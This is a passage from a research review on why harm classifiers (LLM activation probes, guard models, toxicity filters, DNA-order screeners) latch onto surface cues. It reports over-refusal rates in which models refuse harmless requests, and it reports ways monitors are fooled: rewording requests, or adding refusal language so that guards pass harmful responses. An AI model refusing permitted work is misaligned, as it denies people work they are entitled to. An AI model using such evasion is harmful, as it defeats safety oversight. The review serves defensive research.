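Other probes score much higher. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and reported F1 scores of 99.1, 82.7 and 83.5 percent on three datasets. They conclude that the model already encodes safety information in a form that simple classifiers can use.

Each of these tests used the same dataset that the probe's training examples came from, and the 99.1 percent covers only plainly worded requests. The probe is also a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. A classifier that large might learn to infer harm from words encoded in the activations, even if the language model had not inferred it.

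High scores of this kind can drop sharply on new data. The probes in Wang, Wei and colleagues' *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98 percent accurate on the kinds of data they were trained on. They correctly labeled only 0 to 43 percent of harmful requests from two other datasets, but 79 to 95 percent of new harmless requests, so they were labeling most requests of both kinds harmless. One probe for Gemma-3-27B correctly labeled 90 percent of the harmless requests and about 1 percent of the harmful ones, which is no better than guessing.

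A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate on the familiar data, so the probes could have done well there by using surface cues. Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased a selection of them, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful requests are typically phrased. However, GPT-4o had to choose replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals, which could produce odd text, so paraphrasing may have helped partly by making the sentences normal again.

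When asked directly, the language models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of requests correctly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to detect this understanding. That may be right, but if counting words works nearly as well on such datasets, a language model's high score is not strong evidence of understanding either. Asking the question may also change what the model encodes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that asking a model to classify its input, even into meaningless categories, makes its activations easier to separate across datasets.

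Probes seem to learn more when they cannot rely on keywords. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions share alarming words. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on question types left out of their training, on the same measure Zhou used, where guessing gives 0.5. The best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.73. The probes were trained on base models, which developers had not yet trained as chatbots, so some ability to separate harm from alarming words apparently exists before that training.

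On requests from another dataset, OR-Bench, the probes' scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of requests that sounded harmful but were harmless, and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe questions caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the OR-Bench labels, which come from automated moderation. But Tsatsos reasonably concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

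Latent Guard has the same weakness. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. On familiar data, all their activation-based monitors scored at least 0.998 on the measure Tsatsos used. On the reworded requests, the original Latent Guard scored 0.62. The table shows how monitors did on the reworded requests after training on 2,000 examples of each kind, with activations taken from the end of the instruction. Llama Guard 3 was trained separately. The last column gives the share of harmful requests caught when each monitor flags as many harmless requests as the model refuses.

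| | Ranking score | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

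A sentence embedding, which is a numerical summary of the text from a separate, much smaller model, worked about as well as the language model's own activations, so on these requests the activations added little to what the text already provided. For plainly worded requests, the evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that models recognize harm but fail to act on it. When the wording is misleading, the internal signal also gets worse, so at least some of the mistakes probably occur because the model doesn't recognize the harm.

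Reading Latent Guard's signal at the end of the template raised the share of harmful requests it caught to 43.9 percent, but the signal there follows the model's own decision. Part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' phrase matching had counted as answers. Of 135 supposed answers to harmful requests that were checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Studies that detect refusals by their phrasing can therefore also overstate how often models recognize harm and answer anyway.

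Different designs may generalize better. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combines signals from many layers and reports better results than open guard models on unfamiliar benchmarks. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

In one of Mishra and colleagues' comparisons, activations clearly contained useful information that a classifier did not get from sentence embeddings. The researchers changed one or two words in ordinary instructions to make them sound violent or criminal. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many of these harmless requests as the model refused. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did, while a neural network trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples caught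 only 3 points more. The training data included similar alarming but harmless requests, which helped the probes, but the embedding classifier did not learn the distinction from them. At this threshold, however, the linear probe also flagged 59 percent of harmless requests with a different kind of misleading wording.

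## Content filters and DNA-order screening

Some classifiers only flag harm. Content filters label text as harmful or harmless, and DNA manufacturers use similar software to screen the genetic sequences their customers order. Even with this narrow task, a classifier can confuse harm with whatever usually accompanies it.

### Identity words in toxicity filters

Early toxicity filters often flagged comments that mentioned a group without attacking it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a filter trained on about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labeled toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. A comment with this word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, so the word helped the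 filter predict the labels. The filter then gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

In that sentence the word is a surface cue, because replacing it with "tall" would neither help nor harm anyone. Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages containing the overrepresented identity words to the filter's training data. This reduced the bias without making the filter less accurate overall.

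### Refusal language in guard models

Identity words caused false alarms, but some of today's guard models have the opposite problem. They miss harm because they learned to treat refusal as a sign of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

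Most of these labels are probably correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But developers tend to get harmless responses from models trained to refuse and harmful ones from models without that training, so the data contain almost no responses that include both refusal language and harmful material. A guard can then learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, and nothing in WildGuardMix would correct it.

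Feng and colleagues found that refusal language in a harmful response could cause guards to label it harmless. The failure rate is the share of all harmful test responses that a guard caught in their original form but missed when refusal language was present. They also measured failures with neutral control text. The table shows both rates in percent for the five guards whose training data are known.

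| | Training data | With refusal language | With control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard initially caught 67.4 percent of the harmful responses, so a failure rate of 37.7 percent means it then caught only about 30 percent. Its failure rate on a second test set was 59.4 percent. Four guards with undisclosed training data also had the problem to varying degrees, and smaller versions of a guard generally did worse than larger ones.

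Five of the nine guards also report whether a response is a refusal, which makes it possible to check whether their harm verdicts changed because they misclassified these responses as refusals. When refusal language changed a guard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict in only 19 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the guard. Misclassification therefore doesn't seem to explain many of the changed harm verdicts.

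The two guards in the bottom rows of the table were barely more sensitive to refusal language than to control text. They initially detected 71.3 and 64.9 percent of the harmful responses, about as many as WildGuard. Their training data come from Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 generated safe responses, many of which offer other help, explain the possible harm or redirect the conversation.

Adding safe responses that change the subject may help because a guard can't recognize them by looking for a refusal, so it has to learn something else about the content. Refusal language still predicts safety, though, because none of the harmful responses are refusals. This explanation fits the results, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Training the same model separately on each dataset would be a better test.

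### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They gave each small component of the network an on-off switch and had an algorithm divide the components into two sets. One set had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts on ordinary refusals and answers, and the other had to reproduce 300 mistakes that refusal language had caused. A penalty kept the second set small. The researchers then permanently switched off that set, which contained between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of the components.

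The average failure rate fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The repair also worked on datasets that weren't used to develop it, and the guards could still recognize real refusals. Their average F1 score on unaltered responses fell only slightly, from 75.3 to 75.0.

False alarms rose even though the F1 score stayed stable. The F1 scores and the published shares of harmful responses caught imply that the average guard flagged 3.7 percent of harmless responses before the repair and 5.8 percent afterwards. A guard that flags more responses is less likely to switch a verdict from harmful to harmless, so some of the improvement may be a general shift toward caution. This is most plausible for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, whose false alarms rose from 79 to 168 on 1,406 harmless responses. WildGuard's rose only from 29 to 47 while its failure rate dropped from 37.7 to 2.9 percent, so there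 the repair seems to have removed most of the shortcut itself.

### Why DNA screening compares sequences

A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, the chain folds into a protein, and the protein's shape and chemistry determine what it does in a cell. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Before making the DNA, many companies use software to compare the ordered sequence with a database of known sequences. If the closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order and a person reviews it.

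DNA-order screening uses sequence similarity as a proxy for function, which works quite well for natural proteins. Related organisms inherit their genes from a common ancestor, and mutations that ruin an important protein tend to die out, so proteins with similar sequences usually do similar things. But a toxin's resemblance to a database entry isn't what makes it poisonous, so *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) calls sequence identity "a correlate" of what screening is meant to find.

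For known sequences, the correlate is good enough. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) ran 999 fragments of bacterial and viral DNA through six screening tools. Each tool caught at least 95 percent of the dangerous fragments and correctly labeled at least 97 percent of all fragments. The false alarms show that the tools were responding to similarity to dangerous sequences. Of the 33 false alarms, 17 were on fragments from *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain with dangerous relatives. The only harmless fragment that two tools flagged comes from a gene for an ordinary metabolic enzyme.

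Some of the disagreements were about what counts as dangerous. One tool cleared a fragment of a metabolic gene from a regulated bacterium because it classified the gene as housekeeping. The test labeled the fragment dangerous because a public database lists the gene as a virulence factor. Experiments link the gene to the bacterium's ability to survive inside its host, but harmless bacteria have versions of it too.

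Both sides have a point, because whether changing a feature affects harm can depend on the other features, written $R$ in the definition of a functional property. Removing this gene may make the pathogen less dangerous, but adding it to a harmless microbe presumably would not create a pathogen. For a company deciding whether to ship one gene, the effect of adding it is usually the relevant one. Laird and colleagues similarly warn that such experiments don't by themselves prove that a gene is a sequence of concern.

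A sequence can also look unlike any known threat and still encode a harmful function, which is the more dangerous kind of mismatch. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software could miss AI-redesigned variants of dangerous proteins, and that patches greatly improved detection. The team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many variants would have functioned (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). The 2026 follow-up found the patched tools effective against widely used design software, but warned that they would stop working if future software could design functional proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones.

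### Screening by predicted function

*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) proposes screening for function more directly. Software would predict a protein's molecular properties, such as its folded shape or what it binds to, and flag the order if these suggest that the protein could contribute to poisoning or disease. Ideally, this would catch a redesigned toxin whatever its sequence, without flagging a housekeeping gene from a dangerous bacterium.

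They argue that this is feasible because so few protein sequences are functional. A working protein has to fold properly and hold certain parts in precise positions, and perhaps fewer than one sequence in $10^{11}$ can perform even a simple binding function. These constraints produce regularities that a model can learn.

Screening also doesn't require a full account of what a protein does. Abel and colleagues suggest small specialist models that each check whether a single harmful function can be confidently ruled out. An order would pass if the function is ruled out, and go to a reviewer if the function seems likely or the model is unsure. The researchers would start with toxins that attack cells, because biologists understand best how those work, and leave functions that depend heavily on the host for later.

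Using many specialist models can increase false alarms. If 100 models each independently flagged 1 percent of harmless orders, then $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent, of harmless orders would raise at least one alarm. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off may get worse with more models, and suggest combining predictions of several properties into one profile.

Accuracy is the larger obstacle. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, note that models that predict protein function do substantially worse on rare functions, including those that cause disease, than on common ones. The available measurements also come overwhelmingly from natural proteins and their close mutants, although function prediction would be most useful for designed proteins that resemble neither. According to the 2026 follow-up, no screening tool that predicts function was ready for use that July.

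Proteins with similar predicted structures can also differ in function. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and tested the designs in a laboratory. Some had predicted structures similar to the original but did not keep its activity. Predicted structure is closer to the cause of harm than sequence similarity is, but it is still a proxy, and a screen that relies on it will raise some false alarms by flagging designs like these.

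### Holding out whole families

A model meant to predict protein function can rely on similarity instead, and testing it on a random split of the data can hide this. Proteins come in families of related sequences, so a random split puts most families in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can then recognize a test toxin by its resemblance to a training toxin without having learned what makes either one toxic. Abel and colleagues therefore want validation proteins from different groups of organisms, with little similarity in sequence or structure to the training data. Other hazard detectors should likewise be tested on ways of causing harm that were absent from their training.

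Khan (2025), in *SafeBench-Seq*, measured how much difference this makes. The dataset has 427 toxins and 427 harmless proteins of similar length, grouped into 597 clusters of related sequences. Khan trained three simple classifiers on bulk properties, such as the proportion of each amino acid and the overall electric charge, and tested them once on a random split and once with whole clusters held out. Both tests used the same ranking score Zhou used for probes, where guessing gives 0.5.

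| | Ranking score, random split | Ranking score, clusters held out | Toxins caught at 1% false alarms, random split | Toxins caught at 1% false alarms, clusters held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.871 | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.898 | 0.865 | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Random forest | 0.953 | 0.919 | 26.7% | 12.1% |

When clusters were held out instead of split at random, the ranking scores fell only a little, but the share of toxins caught at a low false-alarm rate was roughly halved. That share matters more to a company that screens mostly harmless orders, but it is also less certain. The held-out test has 146 proteins, so a 1 percent limit allows about one false alarm, and the result depends on how a single harmless protein scores. For the random forest, the 95 percent interval for the share caught runs from 6.7 to 29.6 percent with clusters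 held out and from 20.0 to 84.4 percent with the random split.

Khan also concludes that the classifiers use the order of the amino acids, because performance dropped when each test protein was scrambled. This is doubtful, because scrambling does not change a protein's length, weight or amino-acid proportions, and nearly all the other properties Khan used as inputs follow from these. The drop therefore needs another explanation, and the scores are not good evidence that the classifiers recognize anything about how a toxin works.

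### A perfect score from reading the label

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) reports much better results, using 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database. Each of ten tests holds out the toxins from one group of animals, such as tarantulas or cone snails. The screener combines three signals: similarity to known toxins, the judgment of five language models that read the protein's database entry, and how closely the entry's text resembles the entries of known toxins. Across the ten tests, it caught every held-out toxin and flagged one harmless protein.

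Similarity alone flagged every harmless protein in all ten tests. This follows from how Hasan sets the alarm threshold, using a method called conformal risk control. If $k$ of $n$ toxins in a separate calibration set fall below the threshold, the method requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.05.$$

The calibration sets had 51 to 58 toxins, so the threshold could miss at most one of them. If two of these toxins resemble known toxins no more than harmless proteins do, the threshold has to drop until nearly every protein scores above it. Hasan deliberately measured similarity crudely, as the share of five-amino-acid pieces two proteins have in common, so the result does not show how often commercial software would raise false alarms.

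The perfect detection score is weaker evidence than it looks. The held-out groups contain between 5 and 29 toxins, and a screener that missed 30 percent of toxins would still catch all five in the smallest group 17 percent of the time. The mathematical guarantee assumes that new toxins resemble the calibration toxins. After Hasan corrects for the difference between them, the upper bound on the expected miss rate is still 24 to 49 percent. Hasan also holds out groups of animals, not families of proteins. Four of the ten groups are snakes, so holding out pit vipers leaves other vipers with related venom proteins in the training data.

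A more basic problem is that the screener's input may contain the answer. Two of its three signals come from the protein's database entry, not its sequence, and those two did best on their own, with no misses and no false alarms. The entry includes the protein's name, a description of its function and a list of keywords. Hasan counts a protein as a toxin if that list includes the keyword "Toxin", and describes no step that removes the keyword before the language models read the entry. Hasan also instructs the models to give a high score to anything explicitly annotated as a toxin. This is the same kind of shortcut as the warning sign, except that the keyword always matches the label.

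Even without the keyword, the entry would contain what biologists already knew about the protein. No such entry exists for a newly designed protein, and Hasan leaves dishonest descriptions for future work. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) found in *BioFirewall* that language models judged unreliably when they had to work from the raw sequence. This suggests that CRC-Screen's success comes mainly from the information people wrote in the database entries.

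Ali and colleagues also tested a classifier that uses a protein language model, which learns statistical patterns from large numbers of sequences. When clusters of related proteins were held out, the classifier caught 72 percent of the toxin stand-ins (interval 43 to 89 percent). The table lists this result with the others.

| | What the classifier uses | What the test holds out | Harmful proteins caught | Harmless proteins flagged |
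|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-Screen, similarity only | Shared pieces of sequence | Animal groups | 100% | 100% |
| CRC-Screen, text only | Database entry | Animal groups | 100% | 0% |
| SafeBench-Seq, random forest | Bulk properties | Related sequences | 12% | about 1% |
| BioFirewall's test classifier | Patterns from a protein language model | Related sequences | 72% | 1.1% |

The datasets differ, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap between them makes it plausible that richer models of proteins capture something about function that bulk properties don't. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent may be too high for practical use. According to Science News, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said at a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. If so, almost every flag is a false alarm that somebody has to review.

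### Measuring a protein and judging a text

When two DNA-screening tools disagree about what a protein does, a laboratory can in principle make the protein and test it. Ikonomova and colleagues did this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins, although they warn that such testing takes considerable time, skill and money. Testing the dangerous proteins themselves is also risky. But the result doesn't depend on who labeled the data, so it can expose a wrong label.

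Developers of content filters rely on the judgment of human raters, or of models trained on such judgments, because no instrument measures how harmful a text is. Raters often disagree about this, as they did with the answers in CB-Bench. If raters share a prejudice about identity words, a filter that reproduces it will score well on their labels.

Laboratory measurements can establish what a protein does, but somebody still has to decide which functions are worrying, and Palya and Nelson complain that the field has no workable definition of a sequence of concern. The same protein can also be a poison or a medicine depending on the dose and who receives it, as with botulinum toxin. Companies therefore check their customers as well as the sequences.

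Surface cues are much easier to test in text than in proteins. Adding polite refusal language to a response clearly leaves its harmful material unchanged, so a guard that changes its verdict has made a mistake, even if raters would disagree about how harmful the material is. Changing a protein's sequence, however, may change what the protein does, so without a laboratory test nobody can be sure whether a screener that changes its verdict is wrong.

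## Training systems to recognize harm by its causes

A system that relies on surface cues learned to do so in training, so training is the obvious place to fix the problem. Developers can change the examples or the objective. For language models, they can also train on written reasoning about consequences, or reward safe answers instead of correct refusals.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

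The hazard detector described earlier learned from 100 photographs in which a warning sign matched the label 95 times. Suppose a developer adds a copy of each photograph with the same sign, but with the conductor exposed if it was covered and covered if it was exposed. The two photographs in each pair then have opposite labels, so the sign matches the label in exactly half of the 200. At the start of training, one photograph in each pair pushes the network toward relying on the sign and the other pushes it away with equal force, while both push it toward relying on the conductor. The opposing pushes cancel, so the sign no longer uses up the training signal the network needs to learn about the conductor.

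This is usually called *counterfactual augmentation*, and the twins are minimal pairs. A perfect twin also neutralizes cues nobody thought of, such as litter or lighting, because they are the same in both photographs. Real twins are less closely matched. For example, if all the covers are yellow, yellow predicts safety in every pair, and the developer has replaced one surface cue with another. HomeGuard's edited images, which show the same microwave with either a metal or a ceramic bowl inside, come fairly close to the ideal.

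To study refusal triggers, Xue and colleagues used harmless rewrites of harmful requests, which form near-minimal pairs with the originals. The table shows, in percent, how their Llama 3 model behaved when the harmless part of its training data consisted of these rewrites or of versions further from the originals.

| Harmless training examples | Ordinary chat requests refused | Harmless requests that sound harmful refused | Harmful requests answered |
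|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 5.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| About 22,000 ordinary requests | 57.2 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| 248 close rewrites | 21.1 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Rewrites with one element dropped | 54.6 | – | 3.5 |
| Rewrites with several elements dropped | 60.3 | – | 4.2 |

The closeness of the pairs seems to matter more than the number of examples. Rewrites that dropped a single element of the original request were hardly better than ordinary examples. But training on the close rewrites also let through the most harm, presumably because a harmful request is harder to tell from a harmless one that shares most of its words. According to the paper, the method brings refusals below their original level, but for this model refusals stayed above that level on all five sets of harmless requests. Some rewrites also add assurances that everything is legal, which a model could learn to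 treat as a new sign that a request is safe.

Developers can also vary the cue while keeping the harm the same. Klerings and colleagues found that refusal depends on sentence form and looked for the reason in three open training datasets. Depending on the dataset and the stage of training, 59 to 87 percent of the prompts shared one form. They then trained three copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B: one without safety examples, one with safety examples in the usual form, and one with safety examples paraphrased into varied forms. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at least once in ten tries.

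| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Usual form only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Form with the highest rate before the remedy | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Average of all eight forms | 66 | 41 | 12 |

The worst case fell from 85 to 23 percent. Klerings and colleagues describe it as a fall from 85 to 8 percent, but that covers only the form that had been worst. The usual form rose from 0 to 23 percent and became the new worst case. The average still fell by almost three quarters, so the remedy clearly helped.

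They suggest that the model got worse at handling harmful requests in the usual form because most of the remaining training data consists of harmless requests in that form, while fewer safety examples now use it. If so, sentence form is still a cue, but the usual form now makes the model more likely to answer. General abilities such as arithmetic did not decline. Further tests could check whether the model now refuses harmless requests in unusual forms, since those forms have become more closely associated with refusal.

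Varying a cue removes only that cue, so someone must first think of it. Klerings and colleagues don't present their remedy as a general solution, because every dataset has some bias and nobody has a complete list of misleading signals. Switching off components in guard models has a similar limit, because it starts from known mistakes.

### Looking for features that stay stable

A developer who cannot name the cues may still have data from several places, and a cue often works better in one place than in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this variation to find features that are more likely to be causes. In its example, 80 percent of the cows in pictures from one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90 percent in pictures from another. The correlation is strong in both countries, but the difference suggests that it may not hold elsewhere.

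Suppose the hazard detector trains on equal numbers of photographs from two sites, and the label records whether anyone was injured. The presence of the warning sign matches the label in 90 percent of photographs at site A and 80 percent at site B. The presence of an exposed conductor matches it in 75 percent at both sites, since some exposed conductors carry no current and some injuries have other causes. For a feature that matches the label with probability $p$, the margin with the lowest cross-entropy loss is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

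| Detector uses | Best margin at site A | Best margin at site B | Lowest achievable loss at the worse site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Conductor only | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.56 |

If it had to choose one feature, ordinary training would choose the sign, which is right more often on average. But no single margin is best for the sign at both sites. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) rules out such features:

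$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the input into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, in this case a site. The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best possible at every site, which holds when $\Phi$ picks out the conductor but not when it picks out the sign.

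Because the constraint is hard to enforce exactly, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big).$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero when slightly larger or smaller margins would not reduce the loss at any site, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the example, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 before the conductor alone beats the sign alone, so the result depends heavily on a setting the developer has to choose.

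IRMv1 gives no penalty to a network that always outputs zero, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. Training with IRMv1 can end up close to this useless solution. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one way of optimizing IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks, in both training and testing. That is $\ln 2$, the loss from always giving two classes equal probability. Ordinary training had a higher test loss (0.73 to 1.44), but only because its predictions were confidently wrong. A different optimization procedure lowered IRMv1's test loss to 0.47 and 0.51 on two of the tasks and left it at 0.69 on the third.

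*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss the stable features even on very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. A theorem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that a predictor can have a very small penalty because it uses the stable features on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on inputs far from that data. It then fails in the unfamiliar conditions for which the developer chose IRM.

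*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyzes when the IRMv1 penalty takes effect in a simplified network, where a cue's influence is the product of two weights. The ordinary loss changes in proportion to this product, but the penalty changes with its square. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. Early in training, when the weights are small, the penalty therefore does little to stop the network from learning a cue unless $\lambda$ is very large.

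### Protecting the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimizes the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example.

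The result depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are the two sites, the method selects the sign over the conductor, because the sign has the lower loss at the worse site (0.50 versus 0.56). Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that minimizing the worst environment's loss amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the losses across environments, which need not lead to stable features.

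The method works better if each group is one combination of cue and label, such as yards with a warning sign but no injuries. A detector that uses only the sign gets every yard in that group wrong, but one that uses only the conductor is right about 75 percent of the time in every group, provided its mistakes are unrelated to signs.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on groups of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the second dataset, CelebA, dark hair is correlated with being male, and in the third, MultiNLI, words such as "never" are more common in pairs of sentences that contradict each other. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst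 group.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, usual settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference elsewhere. This is because a large network can memorize every training example, including the 56 atypical ones, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, there is no group left to prioritize. Stopping training early or strongly penalizing large weights prevents this, and the network can then fit some examples only at the expense of others. Group DRO gained up to 79 points over ordinary training with the same early stopping, and 12 to 47 points over the best ordinary result for each dataset, which is a fairer comparison.

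Someone has to know the cue and label it to get these gains. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, which developers often don't have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that group DRO can't protect a group absent from the training data, and that IRM can treat a surface cue as stable if the training environments happen not to vary it. If the sign had matched the label 90 percent of the time at both sites, the data would not have shown that it was unreliable.

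One recent variant relies less on old data by using unlabeled examples from where the model will be used. In a numerical example in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025), it had a lower worst-case loss than both group DRO and ordinary training. This should help when a detector moves to a new site. It helps less against people who deliberately reword harmful requests, because developers may not have examples of the new wording in advance.

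Neither IRM nor group DRO reliably improves on ordinary training. Group DRO has strong results when the cue is known and the training is carefully regularized. The case for IRM is weaker. In Nastl and Hardt's comparison on real tabular data, methods of this type did no better than ordinary models given the causal features.

### Training on reasoning about consequences

A label of "refuse" alone doesn't identify which part of a request was dangerous. Wu and colleagues therefore built CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 requests paired with responses that begin with reasoning about the consequences of fulfilling the request. They collected harmful and harmless requests from existing datasets and generated more harmless ones that sound dangerous. A large reasoning model wrote five responses to each request, and a classifier filtered out requests that had no safe response. The researchers then picked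 one response at random for each remaining request, a step that, as they describe it, could sometimes select an unsafe response.

Two comparison sets help isolate the effect of the reasoning. SafeChain-4k uses the same requests, with general safety reasoning in the responses. WithoutChain-4k has SafeChain's answers with the reasoning removed. The table shows the two trained models' error rates, in percent, on the mismatched cases in CB-Bench. The last column is the sum of the two error rates, which would be about 100 for a model that decides at random.

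| | Missed harm | Over-refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-7B* | | | |
| Before training | 60.6 | 26.0 | 86.6 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7 | 53.2 | 69.9 |
| *Mistral-7B* | | | |
| Before training | 70.1 | 17.3 | 87.4 |
| Answers without reasoning | 8.7 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| General safety reasoning | 24.6 | 52.9 | 77.5 |
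| Reasoning about consequences | 20.0 | 51.3 | 71.3 |

CS-Chain reduced Qwen's missed harm by 44 percentage points but raised its over-refusal by 27, so more than half of the apparent gain is a shift toward caution. Training on answers without reasoning produced little beyond such a shift, since the sum of missed harm and over-refusal fell by only 3 points.

Adding general safety reasoning lowered Qwen's sum by another 9.1 points, and adding reasoning about consequences lowered it by a further 4.6. For Mistral, the reductions were 5.4 and 6.2 points. Consequence reasoning therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to two fifths of each model's total improvement in separating the two kinds of request.

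Even this may give CS-Chain too much credit. Each rate is based on at most 150 groups of requests, so the differences of 2 to 5 points between CS-Chain and SafeChain could be due to chance, although all four go in the same direction. The paper also lists a much larger teacher model for CS-Chain (275 billion parameters) than for SafeChain (30 billion). If that is correct, the larger teacher might explain the differences.

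Results on other tests are mixed but mostly favorable. After training on CS-Chain, Qwen answered 18.6 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 41.0 percent before training and 22.1 percent after training on SafeChain. It answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless questions (70.6 percent, up from 65.6), while Mistral answered slightly fewer. Qwen improved on XSTest even though its over-refusal on CB-Bench doubled. On one class of altered harmful requests, both models did better after training without reasoning than after training on CS-Chain.

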